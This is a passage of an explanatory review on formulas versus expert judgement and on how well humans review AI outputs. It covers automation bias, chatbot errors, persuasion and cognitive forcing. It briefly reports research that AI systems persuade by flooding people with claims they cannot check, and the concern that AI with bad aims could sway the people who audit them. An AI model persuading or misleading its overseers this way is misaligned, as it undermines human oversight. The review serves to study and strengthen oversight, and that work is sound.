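Still, nearly half of the studies were ties, so the results show that experts rarely do better than formulas, but not that they usually do worse. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas tend to be cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

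### Why formulas beat experts

Experts who combine facts in their heads lose accuracy because they give some facts too much weight and others too little, and because they apply their own weights inconsistently. An admissions officer may give a lot of weight to an applicant's interview on Monday and hardly consider a similar interview on Friday, whereas an equation gives both the same weight.

Consistency seems to account for much of the formula's advantage. Formulas that weight every factor equally often predict very well, although in Grove's meta-analysis those with carefully chosen weights did best. A formula built to imitate an expert's judgements can also predict better than the expert, because it applies the expert's usual policy without the lapses. Grove and Meehl call this the "Goldberg paradox", after the psychologist Lewis Goldberg.

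Extra information can't make up for these weaknesses unless the expert uses it well. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from their files, several test results and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as an equation that used only aptitude test scores and school grades, and men's grades less well.

These studies compare ways of combining information, however, and people often supplied that information. A 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, including some psychiatrists' impressions of a patient's character. Among the 139 patients who did not improve, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 85% and the psychiatric staff for 49%. The staff also judged the outcomes later, which probably made their predictions look more accurate. The result suggests that people can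 be good at noticing what matters in a patient but poor at combining those observations into a prediction. The comparison may therefore cast less doubt on Aristotle's perception of particulars than on experts' final judgements.

Some clinicians object that statistics describe groups and are irrelevant to a unique person. Susienka makes a similar objection about sentencing. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner whose captor forces him to play Russian roulette once, but lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. Anyone in his position would care about the odds, even though he will pull the trigger only once.

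### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula could miss something obvious. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to trust the equation. Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any rare but decisive fact that a formula leaves out. Each such fact is rare, but many different ones may together affect a sizeable group of people.

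A broken leg justifies an override because the injury and its effect are both almost certain. Anyone can see the cast, and a person in a hip cast stays at home. The special circumstances that experts usually cite are much less certain. A parole board member who feels sure that a prisoner's new relationship will keep him out of trouble may be wrong about how serious the relationship is and about how far such relationships prevent crime.

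Grove and Meehl argue that experts see too many "broken legs", or exceptional cases that justify departing from a formula. When an expert and a formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the expert were right in most of those cases, she would be more accurate overall. Comparative studies rarely find this, so experts must tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula. By the same reasoning, human review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right.

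Experts may not notice this about themselves, because they remember correcting the formula's mistakes and forget introducing their own. The outcomes they see can also mislead them. If a board member refuses parole to someone the formula rated as safe, she never finds out whether he would have reoffended.

Experts sometimes disagree with a formula because they have spotted a broken leg, but often they have just weighed the same facts differently, or inconsistently. Suppose an expert disagrees with a formula in 20 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Four of the 20 involve broken legs, and she is right in all four. The other 16 come from inconsistent weighing, and she is right in only five. The formula is then right in 11 of the 20 disagreements and she is right in nine, so the formula looks better. Yet if she overrode it only for the four broken legs, they would get 15 of the 20 right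 between them, compared with 11 if all overrides were forbidden.

Grove and Meehl accept that something like this may be happening, and suggest that experts should occasionally override a formula, but with a high threshold. At the time, they knew of no study that had tested the idea. A modern AI system that reads a patient's whole record may leave fewer important facts for a doctor to catch than Burgess's 21-fact formula did, but it can still miss what nobody has written down.

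### Do people and AI do better together?

Grove and Meehl criticized clinicians who said they used both a formula and their own judgement. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him. Human review of AI decisions uses both methods and lets the person settle disagreements, so its accuracy depends on how well the person does this.

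*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person received the AI system's input and made the final decision. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

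People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is demanding, since an organisation does not always know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. But it is the right test of the claim that human review makes an accurate system more accurate.

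The results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI system's own, by 0.54. Three tasks within one set of experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI system, included an example of each:

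| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people working with the AI system were much more accurate than people alone, but slightly less accurate than the AI system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly. If it is right, human review is a weaker check, because people are least able to correct a machine where it most outperforms them.

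The kind of task also mattered. In deciding tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In creating tasks, such as writing text or making an image, they did better by 0.19. That gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Someone making an image can supply the idea and let the AI system fill in routine detail. In most of the deciding tasks, the person and the AI system each produced a complete answer, and the person had to choose between them. Most of the decisions that reviewers approve in courts, hospitals and benefits offices also require this kind of choice.

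Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined generative AI, which produces text or images, using an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI system by itself, the combination again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The disadvantage therefore persisted when researchers moved to more capable and flexible systems, but the larger figure does not show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the ranges of uncertainty in 2024 and 2026 overlap.

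AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on another company's model did the same, and it agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions about which papers to include. The study is an example of light human review, and the researchers want larger independent audits. Because the study includes only peer-reviewed experiments, most of the models it covers are probably older than those organisations were using by October 2026.

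Both meta-analyses give some reason to change how people and AI systems share work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI system did better when each handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Only three of the experiments in the earlier analysis divided the work in advance, and in most a person made the final decision on every case. The average loss across those experiments is therefore weak evidence about arrangements in which a person steps in only where she is likely to do better.

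### How a less accurate reviewer can help

The people identified birds more accurately than the AI system did. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still improve its results if she errs on different cases and knows when to step in.

For example, suppose an AI tool and a radiologist each check the same 1,000 CT scans for bleeding. Of these, 100 are from patients who have had brain surgery, and they look unlike most of the scans the tool learned from. The invented figures below show how many scans each read correctly.

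| | 900 ordinary scans | 100 scans after surgery | All 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| Radiologist alone | 720 | 90 | 810 |
| Radiologist decides only the scans after surgery | 855 | 90 | 945 |

If the radiologist overrides the tool whenever she disagrees with it, the final answer is always hers, and accuracy falls from 90.5% to 81%. If she decides only the scans of patients who have had surgery, accuracy rises to 94.5%, higher than she or the tool could achieve alone. This is because she leaves the ordinary scans, where she makes most of her mistakes, to the tool.

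She doesn't improve accuracy if she also gets only 50 of the surgical scans right. Making different errors from the tool doesn't help either if she can't tell which scans to take over. If she took over 100 scans at random, the expected number of correct answers would fall from 905 to about 896.

Her selection doesn't have to be perfect, though. On average, each surgical scan she takes over adds 0.4 correct answers, and each ordinary one subtracts 0.15. She therefore increases the total number of correct answers as long as she takes over fewer than about 2.7 ordinary scans for every surgical one.

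Here the hospital could send every scan of a patient who has had surgery to a radiologist, so nobody would have to recognise the difficult cases one by one. It can't write such a rule for broken-leg cases, because nobody can list them all in advance, so it has to rely on the radiologist to judge when the tool is unreliable. The hospital can test that judgement by recording what the tool proposed, what she decided and what turned out to be true. Her overall accuracy isn't enough to go on, because a radiologist who is right 81% of the time could be either valuable or harmful as a reviewer.

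### Moral advice

All these comparisons need a correct answer, such as whether a patient had a bleed or a parolee reoffended. Researchers who compare moral advice usually have no such answer, so they ask people to rate the advice instead. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 US adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Without knowing which were which, the participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the author seemed. When the researchers then asked them to identify the source, the participants did better than chance.

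Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, comparing advice from a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These results count against the idea that human moral reasoning is obviously better to readers than a machine's. But they measure how good an answer seems, which can depend on things that do not make it right. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), expressions of emotion, personal views and displays of confidence make users see a language model as more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice. Fluent, sympathetic writing could therefore raise a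 model's ratings even when its advice is poor. It can do the same for human columnists, so high ratings are weak evidence of wisdom in either case.

Replacing ordinary readers with experts would not fully solve the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's answers to cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists do disagree about both principles and cases. A program trained this way can at best predict what its trainer would say. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) says philosophers still need to examine the assumption that there is any moral expertise for a machine to acquire. Doubting that assumption gives no reason to prefer human experts, because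 the doubt applies equally to them.

Practical wisdom also involves more than writing a good answer to a question someone else has described. Suppose a woman asks whether she should move her elderly father into a care home. She describes his falls, the cost and her brother's objections, and a columnist and a language model both send thoughtful replies. A friend who visits her notices that she is exhausted and has stopped seeing her own doctor, which she did not think to mention. The friend can also revise her advice next month if the move goes badly. Rating the two written replies would not measure the ability to notice what matters or to revise advice. It also would not show that a language model lacks these abilities, since it might have asked the woman how she was coping. To test for them, researchers would have to let human and machine advisers ask questions, leave important facts for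 them to discover, and follow what happened to the people who took their advice.

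## Experiments on when reviewers accept wrong advice

A less accurate reviewer can improve a machine's results only if she overrules it mainly when it is wrong. Psychologists test whether people do this by giving them a series of problems with advice from a machine, making some of the advice wrong, and recording who follows it. In the most informative experiments, other participants solve the same problems without advice, because people who accept a wrong answer might have reached it anyway. If 60% of readers miss a tumour after a wrong suggestion, and 50% miss it when working alone, the suggestion misled only about one reader in ten.

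### Missed problems and wrong actions

Much of the early work came from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the computer. The students who had only their instruments did better, responding to problems at a much higher rate.

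Psychologists separate two kinds of error in such tasks. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, for example when a CT tool does not flag a bleed and the radiologist misses it too. She makes a commission error when she follows a wrong instruction although other information contradicts it, for example when the tool reports a bleed that isn't there and the radiologist copies it into her report.

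A reviewer can avoid a commission error by checking the proposal in front of her. Omission errors are harder to avoid because she has to keep searching when nothing prompts her to. This may be why training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors in a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

Professional pilots make both kinds of error too. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots of aircraft with computerised displays flew simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. When they later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer may therefore sincerely say that she checked the evidence when she did not.

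### Radiologists and pathologists

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which served to establish the system's credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

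The last column of the table combines the two accuracy rates, weighting them by the 28 correct suggestions and the 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy over all 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Even so, the very experienced radiologists accepted many of the wrong ratings. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. The very experienced radiologists were barely more accurate than that, and the other two groups were less accurate.

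Dratsch and colleagues compared images that had right suggestions with images that had wrong ones, not readers with and without suggestions. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the AI system wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at these images. They seem to have searched less, rather than searching thoroughly and then deferring to the AI.

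People follow wrong advice from other people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it had that label. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice.

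Some experiments report much lower rates of error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI system's estimate. The question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved to the AI system's side of this threshold 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, which is about 7% of all assessments. This figure is not directly comparable with the mammography results, because it includes assessments in which the AI system was right, while Dratsch and colleagues calculated accuracy for the wrong suggestions separately. The pathology experts had also committed to an estimate before they saw the advice.

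### Wrong answers from chatbots

Unlike a mammography tool, which produces a rating, a chatbot can answer almost any question and give reasons. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The study used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

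In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could ask ChatGPT whenever they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. As reviewers, they had a detection rate of about 20% and a false-override rate of about 7%.

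People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by only about 14 percentage points, even though 79.8% followed it, because people working alone already got more than half of the puzzles wrong and the chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones. The 14 points include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, so the drop was probably larger for those who did.

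Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its advice was wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers. This is a problem for any review system that relies on people to flag the cases they feel unsure about.

"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this. The participants had no reason to expect the assistant to be wrong half the time, and ordinary reliance on a usually good source would look the same in the data. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group overrode 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed slightly more of the right advice. So some of the deference came from a fixable lack of effort or information. But even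 the group with pay and feedback accepted most of the wrong advice.

Doctors know far more about their cases than these participants knew about puzzles. In *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The study randomly assigned physicians in a 1:1 ratio to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

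Like the mammography experiment, this trial compared bad advice with good advice, so the gap does not show how the doctors would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

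### Explanations that persuade

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on whether reviewers do better when AI advice comes with reasons they can check. It took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts and the rest community screeners, decided which of 48 early-stage projects should advance. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation without reasons, and some saw one with a written rationale.

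Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject a project. Written rationales increased their reliance on the AI system. The more persuasive a rationale was, and the more consistently it treated the different criteria, the more it swayed them. Both groups with AI outperformed the people who screened alone, so agreement isn't a fault in itself. But a rationale for a wrong recommendation can also be persuasive and consistent. Mistaken rejections are a particular worry in a first round of screening because later judges never see the rejected projects, whereas they may still find the flaws in a weak project that got through.

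Citations can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with CORA, a system the researchers built to answer questions about skin conditions with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer.

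When physicians had the wrong answer and CORA had the right one, they switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, but only 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

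These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who was already starting to agree with CORA's answer may have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive. Still, relying on citations was reasonable, because CORA was right about 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a citation supportive, and only 66% otherwise. The physicians erred when a source seemed to support an incorrect answer.

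The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research at Columbia University, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A chatbot's explanation had a particularly strong effect when it came first.

A reviewer who can question an AI system about its proposal is exposed to more persuasion than one who reads a fixed rationale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how strong that persuasion can be. The 6,923 participants chatted by text with a human or an AI system without knowing which. In most conversations, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and participants rated their agreement with it out of 100 before and after.

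Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. After being coached with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still moved opinion less than the AI did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence on average and AI by about 21 pence.

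The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were inaccurate. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up, and they felt as well informed after false claims as after true ones.

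A benefits officer who asks an AI system why it proposes to refuse a claim could therefore receive dozens of statements, check two or three, and feel that she understands the case. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related concern that AI systems with bad aims could sway the people who audit them.

This evidence about reviewers is indirect. The participants were paid survey-takers discussing political questions, which have no agreed answer, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them. A radiologist can check advice against the scan, and a benefits officer can check it against the file. But knowing more about the issue gave participants only modest protection. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk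 from 12.9 points to 1.9, but an official who refused a claim on the afternoon of the conversation would have acted before the effect faded.

### Trust, time pressure and shared responsibility

People might also follow wrong advice because the system has earned their trust. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to create such trust, but every radiologist saw them, so their effect can't be measured. Shaw and Nave found that people who reported more trust in AI were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, but they asked about trust after the puzzles, so the reported trust may partly reflect how people had just behaved.

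In two experiments, time pressure made people less accurate but no more likely to accept wrong advice. Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which had 485 participants, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 32.6% of the puzzles, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Among participants who consulted the chatbot, those with the time limit followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the others. In the pathology experiment, experts under time pressure abandoned right answers just as often as those without it, at about 7%, but their estimates ended up further from the truth. Haste may harm review mainly by weakening the reviewer's own judgement, which gives her less basis for questioning the machine's.

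*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to confirm independently. A reviewer can quickly see whether a letter names the right patient, but to check a predicted risk of relapse she might have to redo the whole assessment.

Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people flying alone. Each crew member may have relied on the other to keep watch, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, or both may have trusted the same display. The result fits either explanation, and in both cases a second person adds less protection than they would if the two made errors independently. If their errors were independent, two people who each missed 40% of the problems would together miss only 16%.

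A stronger sense of responsibility might help. Mosier and colleagues made some of the professional pilots in their experiment accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This does not show that an employer could produce the same care by telling staff they are responsible, because careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable.

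### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring correct advice from a machine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked on diagnostic cases, and the others had only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

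*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In one, doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether they consulted the AI system before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Such trials suggest that doctors leave good advice unused, but not that they read and reject it, because a doctor may ask the chatbot a poor question or not ask it anything. The CORA experiment is more informative because every physician saw the system's answer to every question. The counts below follow from figures that Chanda and colleagues report on 736 decisions.

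| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. But CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. In most of those 67 cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing the right one. In this experiment, physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they would have lost by accepting everything, even though they also accepted some dangerous advice.

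Some of those rejections were reasonable at the time, because the physicians saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources. The same kind of doubt protected them in most of the cases in which CORA was wrong. In the mammography experiment, the same radiologists who followed many wrong suggestions also misread about a fifth of the images for which the suggestion was right. They couldn't reliably tell the good suggestions from the bad, which is a different problem from being too trusting or too sceptical.

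### Rare errors

Wrong advice made up 30% of the suggestions in the main mammography test and about half of the chatbot's answers to the puzzles. A hospital would not keep a tool that was wrong so often, and a tool's error rate affects how a sensible reviewer should treat its advice.

Consider a radiologist who is right about 80% of scans, whether or not the tool is, in a task with two possible answers. If the tool is wrong 30% of the time and she disagrees with it, the chance that the tool is the one at fault is

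(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 63%.

She should usually trust herself. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time, the same calculation gives a 7.5% chance that the tool is at fault, so she should usually give way in an ordinary disagreement. Deferring to this tool would therefore be sensible, even though the same behavior looks like a bias with the less accurate one. Some evidence should still persuade her to override the better tool. If she sees something on a scan that she would get wrong only once in a thousand times, the chance that the tool is at fault is about 95%.

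Experiments with frequent errors may therefore make professionals look more gullible than they are, by penalising a habit that usually serves them well. They may also make review look better than it is, because participants who see a wrong answer every few minutes have reason to stay alert, whereas someone who has approved 200 correct reports since last seeing an error does not. Researchers cannot adjust the percentages to correct for this, because the two effects bias the results in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown.

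Short experiments also leave out much of a professional's ordinary work. Misreading a planted case hurts nobody, and participants don't get phone calls the next day with questions about their readings. A radiologist who has used a tool for a year may have learned which bleeds it misses, or she may have stopped looking for them and lost some of her skill. An experiment that lasts an afternoon and uses 50 images can't show which is more likely.

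One trial in real clinics found less sign of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by specialists with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as evidence that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. That is encouraging, but nobody had planted errors in the chatbot's work. If its assessments were mostly sound, the doctors would have written much the same notes whether they deferred to it or thought for themselves.

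## Experiments on making review a real check

Telling reviewers to trust a machine more, or less, does not help them distinguish its good proposals from its bad ones. Researchers have therefore varied when reviewers see the machine's advice and what comes with it, planted errors among their cases, sent them only selected cases, and added other reviewers. Selective review has the best field evidence, from a randomised trial in a working cancer screening programme. Airports have long planted fake threats in X-ray images, though it is less clear how much this helps screeners find real ones. Most findings on the timing of advice and on explanations come from experiments with volunteers.

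### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a task that interrupts quick, habitual thinking and makes a person reason about the case. Doctors use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions on 199 paid online participants.

The participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. In two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their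 choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On meals where the AI system was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without any AI still did much better. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a simple delay.

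Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. The published averages imply that accuracy on right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. A difference that small may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the system is often wrong. With a system that errs in 2% of cases, the gain on wrong suggestions would raise overall accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, while the loss on right ones would lower it by about 5.

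Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI system was wrong, so an organisation that chooses software by staff preference may choose the wrong design. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others when an answer counted as correct only if it had both the right ingredient and the best replacement. The two groups gained about equally at picking the ingredient alone.

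For a reviewer with 300 cases a day, a 30-second wait on each would take two and a half hours. Judging each case before seeing the AI's proposal can take longer still, because she has to do the whole task herself. It may also make her defend her first answer. In the CORA experiment, physicians answered alone first and often kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one. No group saw the advice first, however, so the order may not be the cause. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which extends cognitive forcing to plans that an AI system drafts for writing tasks, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

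### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer see where the machine went wrong. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI system had recognised. If the system had missed the rice, for example, rice was not on the list. Participants could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photograph, but few did. In one of the two ordinary designs, the system also showed its confidence level when that was low, but this made no significant difference.

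*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises three other studies that help explain why. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same when explanations showed how much each factor had counted towards the answer. When explanations showed comparable examples, people made better decisions, and they and the AI system together did better than either alone. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people were better at telling the two apart when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice.

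An explanation seems to help when it gives the reviewer something she can test against her own knowledge. A display showing that "income history" contributed 40% to a refusal gives a benefits officer nothing to test. If it shows that the system counted a payment from March twice, she can open the file and check. But she still has to open it, and to notice when a source only seems to support the answer, as some of CORA's citations did.

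Reviewers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, take similar shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Sometimes the reviewer cannot see the error at all. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output, and the agent never fully completed a task. Many different faults in a program can produce the same wrong result on the screen, so the reviewers' comments could not lead the agent to the cause. That is one study of one agent, but ordinary software has the same problem. If a program miscalculates benefits only for families whose income changes mid-month, a reviewer could see ten correct payments and miss the fault.

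### Planted errors

*Autonomous Research Agents* points out that if a review record contains only "accept" or "reject", nobody can tell from it whether the reviewer examined the cases carefully or rubber-stamped them. An organisation can find out by planting errors in some cases and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers attentive, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage search, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more threats.

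Airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe and gets feedback on her answer, and the software records whether she found the threat. At many airports, European Union rules require a screener who scores below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before she returns to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the inserted threats.

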